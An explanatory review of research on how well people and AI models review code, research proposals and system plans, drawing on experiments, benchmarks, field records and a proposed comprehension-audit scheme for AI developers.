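A complete review written by AI influenced developers more strongly. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers had planted 48 issues in small programs, including a maze generator and a to-do list. The developers worked alone on a third of the reviews, started from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4 on another third, and started from a list of every planted issue on the rest. The researchers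 had written that list themselves but presented it as machine-generated.

On average, GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted issues. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50 percent, the same as developers who worked alone. The developers who started from GPT-4's reviews kept 89 percent of its points but found hardly any of the planted issues it had missed. For example, GPT-4 missed a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

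Developers with GPT-4's notes reported more issues in total, 11.8 per review compared with 7.7, but two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional issues as less serious than the planted ones. The notes did not save time or make reviewers more confident. They also led reviewers to focus on the same places. Developers with the notes commented on 371 different lines of code between them, compared with 484 for those who worked alone.

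*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls the notes counterproductive based on this experiment. That is too strong for a single reviewer, who found as many planted issues with the notes as without them, but it might be true of a panel. Three people who start from the same notes will probably read the same lines closely and miss the same faults, so the second and third will add less than they should. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own.

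Since 2024, AI reviewers have come closer to producing the kind of complete list that the researchers had to fake. Developers who received that list usually reported all of the planted issues. They took as long as those who worked alone, because they still had to understand each point and check it against the code. The experiment does not show what reviewers do with a list that contains nearly every fault but omits a serious one. Judging by the GPT-4 group, they might not look much beyond the list. But developers do not accept everything an AI reviewer proposes. In working projects, they adopted 16.6 percent of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5 percent of people's, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026).

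### AI agents reviewing on their own

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents review code without people. A "lights-off" factory is a project in which AI both writes and reviews the code. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, used real bugs instead of planted ones. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects.

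Half of the bugs are ones that a human reviewer pointed out in a pull request and the developer fixed before merging the change. Reviewers missed the other half. Someone reported each of these bugs later, a developer repaired it, and the researchers traced the repaired lines back to the pull request that introduced them. The researchers used language models to remove complaints about style and other matters that were not bugs, which reduced one sample of 8,639 discussion threads to 865. They checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and considered 37 valid.

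For each task, an agent receives a copy of the project as it was at the time, without its later history. Nobody tells the agent that the change contains a bug. It writes a list of findings, ranked by severity, and three language models vote on whether any of the first five describes the known bug. On 40 reviews that the researchers also judged, the panel agreed with them almost perfectly.

The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, and caught 71.9 percent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, five months older, caught 47.7 percent. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. Opus 5 caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2 percent of the bugs that had got past whatever review the project gave the code.

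Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50 percent of the bugs and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent. The first figure is 50 percent because the researchers drew half of the benchmark's bugs from those that people had caught. They calculated the second by adding the 64.2 percent of the remaining bugs that the best agent caught. Nobody tested people and agents working together. The calculation assumes that reviewers who had the agent's list would still find everything they found without it. The experiment with GPT-4's notes gives some reason to doubt this assumption, which is more plausible if people finish their own review first.

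The agents performed up to 25.5 percent worse on 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company. Bugs in the private code were less often visible in the changed lines (22.8 percent, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source tasks), and more of them required knowledge of the rest of the project. The difference in visibility explained only about a fifth of the performance gap. Memorisation may explain some of the rest, because models train on public code, which could include later fixes for the bugs in the benchmark. The private code was not in their training data. An organisation with its own unpublished code will therefore probably see results closer to the lower figures.

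In the open-source tasks, agents were also better at finding visible bugs and worse at reviewing large changes. Some relied on misleading code comments or change descriptions. They mostly read and searched, and seldom ran the program. They were better than people at catching severe bugs, but worse at catching problems that would make the code hard to maintain.

As with the security reviewers, better instructions helped at little extra cost. A prompt that encouraged agents to explore more thoroughly improved detection by up to 5.8 percent and raised the cost by 10 percent. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7 percent at more than five times the cost.

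CRBugBench measures only whether an agent finds the known bug. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the score doesn't account for how many of the other findings were worth a developer's time. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has discovered.

AI reviewers can seem almost useless when the problems are not bugs in the usual sense. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied instruction files, in which developers tell coding agents in ordinary prose how to behave in a project. They gathered 1,962 concerns that people had raised about changes to such files and checked that each was justified. Three widely used AI agents reviewed the same changes and raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of those concerns.

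Human reviewers often asked whether a rule was true, up to date or needed. One file told agents to build the software with a version of the Go programming language that did not yet exist. Compilers and tests can't check whether a written rule is necessary, so these reviewers were doing something close to conceptual review.

The score understates what the agents can do. They had no web access, so they couldn't look up the version of Go, and they received no credit for valid points that no person had made. CRBugBench does not use human comments as its standard for code, partly for that reason. But these disadvantages don't explain why the agents missed nearly every justified concern about whether a rule was correct or necessary, and their success on CRBugBench is not evidence that they can judge such questions.

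### Faults that the code does not reveal

A reviewer may also need to know a rule that isn't in the code. Zietsman, whose four AI reviewers all missed the same planted bug, ran three small experiments to find out when reviewers need such a rule. Each experiment used five short functions with one bug in each, and AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification.

The five bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Anthropic's Claude found all of them every time. In the second experiment, the code broke professional conventions in fields such as insurance and finance. At first, a comment in each function stated the convention, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comment. Zietsman realised that the comments served as specifications and replaced them with neutral descriptions.

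Claude still found three of the bugs every time, apparently because the code contained hints, such as a year fixed at 365 days. It found a fourth in four of five reviews. It never found the last, which was in a function that used a straight line to estimate interest rates between two known points, although the bond market's convention is a logarithmic method. In all five reviews, Claude raised a concern about sorting instead and said the function was correct.

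In the third experiment, Zietsman used models from four companies and rules that were harder to guess. The table shows how many out of five reviews found each bug.

| Subject of the rule | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnoses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
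| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

International aviation rules set a final fuel reserve of 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for aircraft with piston engines. The function swapped the two figures. The error looks plausible because a larger aircraft might seem to need a larger reserve. All five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the code. Such a review can be worse than none, because the next reader may trust it and not check the figures.

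The medical function broke a rule about the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. Codes from V00 to Y99 describe the external cause of an injury and can't be the principal diagnosis. None of the 20 reviews found the bug, although the rule is in published guidelines. A hospital clerk who codes diagnoses every day could probably have found it from a plain-language description of the function.

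Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are short scenarios that a computer can run against the code, each stating a situation, an action and the required result. These caught every bug. Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison was unfair, because the scenarios targeted bugs whose location was already known. Zietsman also calls the results directional rather than statistically significant, and notes that the bugs were designed to test the hypothesis and that two of the four models came from the same family.

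Small details of the set-up also affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-trading bug in all five reviews at first, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the answer. In an early run, Gemini opened the specification files on the computer before answering, so Zietsman repeated the test without access to those files.

These experiments show that AI reviewers can miss unwritten rules, even with short functions and capable models, but they do not establish how often this happens. The remedy is to write the rule down, although that may not be enough. Zietsman cites research in which language models misjudged whether code met requirements written in ordinary prose, and sometimes rejected correct code. A specification would also not have helped if it had contained the same swapped fuel figures.

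### From planted faults to real reviews

Researchers who plant faults in code have a complete list of what reviewers should find, which ordinary projects lack. They can also assign reviewers to groups at random, so they can be fairly confident that the security instruction, and not some difference between the people, raised detection of the logged password from 3 to 46 percent. The percentages apply less well to other code, because researchers choose faults that are neither obvious nor impossible to find and often adjust the code after pilot runs. Both groups would have done better with easier faults.

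Adding participants does not solve this problem. *Less is More* had 150 reviewers but only two flaws, and the holiday experiment showed how much results can differ between two flaws with the same cause. Repeating a test on AI reviewers can make the results seem more certain than they are. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and function in Zietsman's third experiment, all five reviews had the same outcome, so the 100 reviews provide little more information than 20 would have.

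*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how treating repeated runs as independent can change a conclusion. Kwon ran AI reviewers three times on each of eight cases. A two-pass procedure found the planted fault in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. If all 24 runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. After Kwon accounted for reusing the same eight cases, the figure rose to 6.25 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold. Two passes may still be better, but eight cases are too few to be sure.

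The people in these experiments also worked under unusual conditions, reviewing a few hundred lines of unfamiliar code for a program that nobody would use. Reviewers in a real team know the project and can ask the author what a line is for, which should help them, but they also have deadlines and other work, and may not want to annoy a colleague. Online experiments also tend to keep the most patient volunteers. In *Less is More*, 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it.

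Another difference is that every participant received faulty code, whereas in ordinary work most changes may contain no serious fault. A low base rate causes the same problem for a reviewer as for the welfare scorer. If 20 of 1,000 changes have a serious fault, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the sound changes reports 12 real faults and 98 false ones. Her colleagues may start to ignore her, even though she would have looked like a good reviewer in an experiment that counted only the faults she found.

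The tasks also gave no credit for questioning a program's purpose. For example, a participant could earn credit for noticing that employees might buy a negative number of holidays, but not for asking whether a company should sell holidays to its staff.

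## Experiments on judging proposals and foreseeing harm

Researchers have no list of planted faults to score a review of a plan against, and they can't check a reviewer's prediction of harm until the system has been in use for a while. They have therefore mostly measured what they can observe sooner, such as which harms people name and how often reviewers agree.

### Who names which harms

*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022) tested whether a crowd could anticipate how algorithmic decision-making would affect society. People's answers covered whether effects would be good or bad, which areas of society they would touch, intangible effects, and problems that also concern specialists, such as privacy and bias. Sorting the answers by topic shows the range of effects people considered, but not how many of their predictions were right. A crowd that makes a wide enough range of predictions can include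 the actual outcome even if most of its predictions are wrong.

Developers know more about their own plans than a crowd does, but they may have little reason to disclose possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that public research funders in the United States, Britain and the EU ask applicants about the impact of their work in language that emphasizes public benefit. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme also asked directly about ethical problems, using a checklist that outside experts could then compare with the proposal. But according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants had to write an ethics annex only if they ticked an item on the checklist, so overlooking a problem could mean less work.

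### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University changed the incentive for applicants to one of its AI funding programmes by withholding funds until a review of their project's risks was complete. Applicants had to write about a page on the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and on what they would do about them. After the programme chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two faculty members read each one, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who set up the review, describe its first year in *ESR*.

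The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once, and eventually recommended all 41 for funding. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects. The panel could recommend refusing a project, but the funding programme made the final decision.

Bernstein and colleagues compared the risks in the applicants' statements for the 35 small proposals with those the panel added. The panel raised at least one new risk on 26 of the proposals. The table gives the number of proposals on which the applicants and the panel raised some of the more common concerns.

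| Concern | In the applicants' statement | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| People missing from the data or the intended users | 18 | 6 |
| Too few perspectives in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel read the statements first and had no need to repeat them, so its low figures don't mean it overlooked those issues. The last row is more informative. It shows that the panel often asked which groups a project might hurt, while applicants seldom asked this about their own projects.

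One of the large proposals was for AI tutors. The panel noticed that a program rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those likely to drop out, who are often poor. The reviewers found this design fault in a written plan, before any code existed. They also raised at least one false alarm, when they asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with indigenous communities near the ice sheets. The team replied that living near an ice sheet does not make a community's sea level change more, and the panel accepted the answer. A reviewer from outside the field will probably ask some such questions, but they take up little time if she can drop them as easily as this panel did.

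Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards, and 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37 percent of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if required. The interviews suggested less influence. Of 16 researchers, four could name something they had changed, including one who was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six expected an influence later, and five saw none. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments could have changed the project, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

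These answers come from people who had just received a grant, and a few had applied partly because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues had no control group and did not know what the researchers would have done without the review. The interviews ended in February 2021, when several projects had barely begun, so the study contains no evidence about harm. Nearly three quarters of those surveyed thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which is different from reducing harm and mostly benefits the researchers.

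Some of the remedies were also weak. One team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After two rounds of discussion, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, and the panel recommended the project. The promise placed no obligation on employers who bought the sensor.

All the panelists were faculty members. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation, so the study does not show whether people who would live with a system foresee harms that professors do not. The researchers also did not test whether a second panel would have raised the same concerns.

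### How far reviewers agree

In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review about a tenth of its submissions, which were finished papers rather than proposals. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

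If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected three quarters of the other's choices. In fact, it rejected about half. NeurIPS committees compare papers for a limited number of places, and many papers are probably close to the threshold for acceptance. Two panels that only have to decide whether a plan is acceptable might agree more often, particularly about very bad plans.

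When reviewers often disagree, a single rejection is easy to get around. Suppose any one panel has a 60 percent chance of rejecting a bad plan from the benefits office, independently of the other panels. If the office may take a rejected plan to a new panel, the chance that at least one of three panels approves it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. The odds are the same for an office that acts in good faith and revises a few sentences after each rejection, if the revisions don't change the plan's substance.

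Reviewers who disagree can still be useful if someone reads their reasons instead of counting their votes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists judge 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two human reviewers of the same paper made mostly different points. Their points overlapped by 3.1 percent on one measure, and on another, a second reviewer raised 25.8 percent of the first one's points. This is a good reason to have several reviewers, since each one adds a lot. An author who answers every point from one reviewer has probably not heard most of what a second would say.

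Three AI reviewers built on models from late 2025 overlapped with each other by 21 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for people on the same measure. The best of them, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were new, in that no person had made them. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore looks worthwhile, but a panel of several AI reviewers would bring less variety than its size suggests.

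### Judging research plans

Reviewers of research plans have no results to judge, unlike reviewers of finished papers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read the proposals for each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

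Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. After discussion, overall agreement was 49 percent. Agreement rose only among judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59 to 68 percent, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the revised comparisons.

Agreement is not accuracy, but under simple assumptions one can be worked out from the other. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of her colleague. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

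a² + (1 − a)²

When researchers agree 53 percent of the time, their accuracy, a, is about 62 percent, and when they agree 68 percent of the time, it is 80 percent. Researchers can therefore be right more often than they agree. If they share a mistaken belief, however, they will be wrong together, as Knight and Leveson's programmers were, and will agree more often than this formula predicts. High agreement is reassuring only if the reviewers tend to make different mistakes.

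The formula also assumes that a better proposal exists, and the recorded discussions cast some doubt on this. In 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6 percent both found the text confusing. Clearer writing or a second reading could settle these disagreements. In 23 percent, the researchers expected different results from the technique, which only an experiment could settle. In 21 percent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A welfare panel would face the same mixture. Its members might misread a sentence about suspended payments, or understand it and disagree about how many wrongly delayed payments are acceptable for each fraud detected.

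For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77 percent of the time. Experts would agree less on ordinary proposals, because these pairs were clear cases. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels at its highest reasoning effort and 48 percent at its lowest. The other models did no better than chance. In their online summary of *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues suggest that future models could do as well as researchers, since Fable 5 already matched 69 percent of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

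The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

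The comparison between models and people is also slightly uneven. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. A commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which is little time to form a considered opinion. The labels also record only preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

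The wording of the prompt can also change how strict an AI reviewer is. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to separate sound research proposals from weak ones and compared their answers with experts' judgments. With a standard prompt, the older open model Llama 3.3 approved every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4 percent of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it rejected 55.6 percent of the weak proposals but also about a quarter of the sound ones. An office that writes a prompt for such a model to do conceptual review is therefore choosing, perhaps unknowingly, between more missed faults and more false alarms.

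### What a trial of conceptual review would need

None of these studies compared the harm done by reviewed systems with the harm done by similar unreviewed systems. Advisory panels in the West Midlands and Amsterdam have considered real public systems, but there is no such comparison for them either. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect, because it follows papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds through later submissions. But a paper can improve without any change to the system it describes.

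A proper trial would need many agencies with systems to launch. Researchers would randomly choose which plans go to a panel, while every plan still went through the usual legal checks and code review. They would have to decide beforehand which harms count and how long after launch to look for them. The people who later examined the complaints, appeals and stopped payments should not know which systems the panel had reviewed. The researchers would also have to account for the plans the panel stopped and any good those systems might have done.

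The main obstacle to such a trial is the number of systems it would need. Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals in a year. If review cut the share of systems causing serious harm from one in five to one in ten, the trial would need about 200 systems in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If review cut the rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would need about 2,300 in each group.

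Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that advance approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that projects need a second ethical review afterwards. A panel that reviews automated systems could likewise check its predictions two years after each launch and count the harms it had correctly foreseen, the harms it had missed, and the predicted harms that never happened.

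Researchers could get a quicker answer by giving reviewers plain descriptions of past systems as they stood before launch, with the names removed. Some of the systems would have gone on to cause documented harm, and others would have run for years without known trouble. The reviewers would predict which were which, and researchers could compare the misses and false alarms of lawyers, caseworkers and people who had been subject to similar systems. The descriptions would be hard to write, because someone who knows how a system failed may give the answer away by what she chooses to mention. Some reviewers will also recognise a famous scandal without its name. AI reviewers would be even harder to test this way, because news reports about the systems may be in their training data.

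## Records of code review in working software teams

Software projects keep a record of every change, including who reviewed it, what the reviewer wrote and how long the review took. Researchers can compare these records with faults found later in the software. Unlike participants in experiments, these reviewers knew the code, worked to their usual deadlines and mostly read changes with no serious faults.

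The records lack random assignment of reviewers to changes. Suppose a team sends its 100 riskiest changes to two reviewers and 100 routine changes to one, and each reviewer independently finds 40 percent of the faults. If 40 of the risky changes contain a fault, about 14 faults get past both reviewers. If 5 of the routine changes contain one, 3 get past the single reviewer. The records will show nearly five times as many escaped faults among changes with two reviewers, although the second reviewer caught about ten that the first had missed. This is called confounding, because the risk of a change affects both how many people review it and how many faults it has.

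Confounding can also make review look more effective than it is. A project that reviews every change probably tests its software more as well, and the tests are part of the reason it has few faults. Researchers can adjust for recorded factors, such as the size of a change, but not for a maintainer's unrecorded hunch that a change looks dangerous.

### Older evidence from open-source projects

The older studies mostly favour review. In a 2014 study of Qt, VTK and ITK by McIntosh and colleagues, participation in reviews helped to predict defects after release (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Thompson and colleagues studied 3,126 open-source projects and found fewer security flaws in those where people reviewed a larger share of the changes (cited in Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *SeRe*). Both results are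 correlations, so some of the benefit may come from other habits of careful projects.

The share of changes reviewed is also a rough measure, because it doesn't show what the reviewers were looking for. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to find comments about security and extracted 6,732 from 373,824 reviews, or 1.8 percent. The classifier probably missed some, but an earlier study of the Chromium project had found only 1 percent. These low figures fit the experiments in which few developers looked for security problems until someone told them to, though reviewers who seldom mention security can still prevent some flaws.

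Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that missed one. They borrowed this case-control method from medicine, where it is used to compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. They studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system that requires reviewers to approve every change. Among 404,878 reviews, they found 516 in which a reviewer pointed out a security flaw and the author accepted the point. They also traced 239 later-reported flaws to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

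| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts running at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control of who has access | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines of code, and miss those that require running the program or understanding more of it. This agrees with the experiments, but the table probably overstates the contrast. The researchers found the successful reviews by searching comments for 105 words, including "race" and "strcpy" (a dangerous function), which would favour flaws that reviewers describe in those words. If a reviewer misses a dangerous function, the later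 report may classify the flaw by the damage it caused. The totals of 516 and 374 don't give a detection rate, because the researchers collected the two groups separately.

Nine of the 18 features that Paul and colleagues measured helped distinguish the groups. The odds that a reviewer caught a security flaw were 4.55 times as high if the change was meant to fix an earlier bug. For example, if reviewers caught half of the flaws in other changes, they would catch about 82 percent of those in bug fixes. Reviewers were also more likely to catch flaws in files they had often reviewed and in changes by authors they had often worked with. They were less likely to catch them when a change was spread over many directories or the file had a long history of changes.

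People who had done more reviews were less likely to catch a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or short of time, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to spot security flaws. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. This could be because reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, or because the project assigned more reviewers to harder changes.

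Paul and colleagues found that longer reviews caught more flaws, and they advise teams not to rush. But they measured a review's length as the time until the project merged or abandoned the change, not the time reviewers spent reading. The change's author has to fix any flaw the reviewer finds, so finding a flaw may have made the review longer.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

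Output per active developer doubled, and by the end the company labelled about 90 percent of its changes as AI-written. It produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI review more of the changes.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
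| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number a person reviewed rose from about 89 to 211, while the number no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without a comment.

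Even so, the share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

One reading is that human review had not been preventing many faults. If it had, a company that made nine times as many changes to its products without human review should have needed to undo more of them. On this view, at least for routine changes, the reviewers' time would be better spent elsewhere.

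Alternatively, reverts may be too coarse a measure. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The welfare scorer's missing wage conversion might never lead to a revert, because the program runs normally and the applicants it harms can't see the cause. Faults in design or purpose are even less likely to lead to one, since the developers may not think anything is wrong.

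Other figures give some reason for concern. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, because they didn't have the company's list of reported problems. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, less than changes overall, so they made up a smaller share of changes. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of changes that did not merge rose from 9 to 15 percent.

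The record can't settle this because several things changed at once. AI reviewers may have caught faults that people used to catch, which is plausible given their results on CRBugBench. The AI that wrote the code also improved during the study, and teams may have skipped human review mostly on safe changes. He et al. could estimate AI's effect on developers' output because people started using it in different months, which let them compare those who had started with colleagues who had not. Everyone shifted to AI review at about the same time, so there was no such comparison group.

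He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. That conclusion is reasonable and helps a company decide whether it can leave small changes to AI reviewers, but it is weak support for dropping human review altogether, since people still reviewed two thirds of the changes. A company that wanted better evidence could randomly choose some low-risk changes to go without human review, then count the faults in both groups for a year.

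### Thinner reviews of more code

Review comments also became less frequent in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 in 2,135 repositories. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand changed lines. In the later period, the rate was 36 percent of that level for changes with traces of AI use and 46 percent for other changes. Many of the other changes may also have involved AI, because some tools leave no trace.

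People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without traces of AI, the same as in 2024. The amount of code changed more, with the median regular contributor submitting 2.8 times as much as before. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as many lines, the number of comments per line would have fallen to about 35 percent of its earlier level. This comparison is rough, because the figure for code covers 337 regular contributors and the comment rates cover everyone. But it fits the company's typical reviewer, who still commented in three reviews a month as the amount of code grew.

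Fewer comments per line do not necessarily mean that more faults get through review. AI-written code can be wordier, so each line may contain less to check, and AI reviewers may now deal with small problems before a person looks. But a reviewer who reads three times as much code in the same time has a third of the time for each line. Review had declined most for 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and less than 30 percent by 2026.

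*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared code changes people made with AI to those they made without it, in the same projects and period. Among merged changes, 79 percent of those made with AI had no comment or review from another person, compared with 20 percent of those made without it. For changes by contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, the figures were 87 and 23 percent. Projects merged these newcomers' AI-assisted changes after an average of about four hours.

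Someone may read a change carefully without commenting on it, and Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy tasks. They did not compare the tasks, so their figures don't show whether reviewers reasonably skipped small changes or neglected serious ones. Among merged changes that AI agents submitted from their own accounts, however, fewer than 2 percent had no human comment or review. Maintainers may be more careful when the account shows that an AI wrote the code.

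Merge rates are just as hard to interpret. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45 percent of AI-written changes that only AI had commented on, and 68 percent of those that only people had commented on. The researchers attribute some of the difference to unhelpful AI comments. But maintainers may also ignore changes they don't want, which would leave those changes with only AI comments.

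Reviewers say their job has become heavier and different. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and received 2,590 usable survey responses. Of those asked, 35 percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One developer said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". About half said that code authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while a quarter said this happened less often.

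At the same time, 71 percent of the developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. More than half now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This is close to conceptual review, although they judge one change at a time and may never consider whether the whole product is a good idea.

Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used AI to review found it no easier to keep up and, if anything, slightly harder. This doesn't show that AI slows reviewers down, because the people with the most work may be the most likely to use it. Only 9 percent of the invited developers responded, and those who were struggling may have been more inclined to respond.

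### Comprehension audits

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that reviewers did not reject changes simply because AI had written them. Reviewers wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it worked and a person who would take responsibility for it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which would make such a person's understanding a condition of release at companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

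The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company. They first learn its systems, much as new engineers would. They then follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases, and watch for signs that people are paying less attention. They select some contributions to audit at random and others because of these signs. A contribution is a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and may consist of hundreds of small code edits across many pull requests.

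The auditors study the contribution without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to explain what the team built, why, and how it can fail. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already understands.

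Bodkin and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that has built a program to run many experiments and pass the best-scoring model to other teams. An auditor asks what happens when an experiment stops early, and the team leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the program fills in each missing score with the median of the completed experiments, so a model from an unfinished experiment could win. The team fails the audit, although someone had reviewed every pull request.

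The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The auditors also report trends across all their audits so the company can correct a general decline in understanding.

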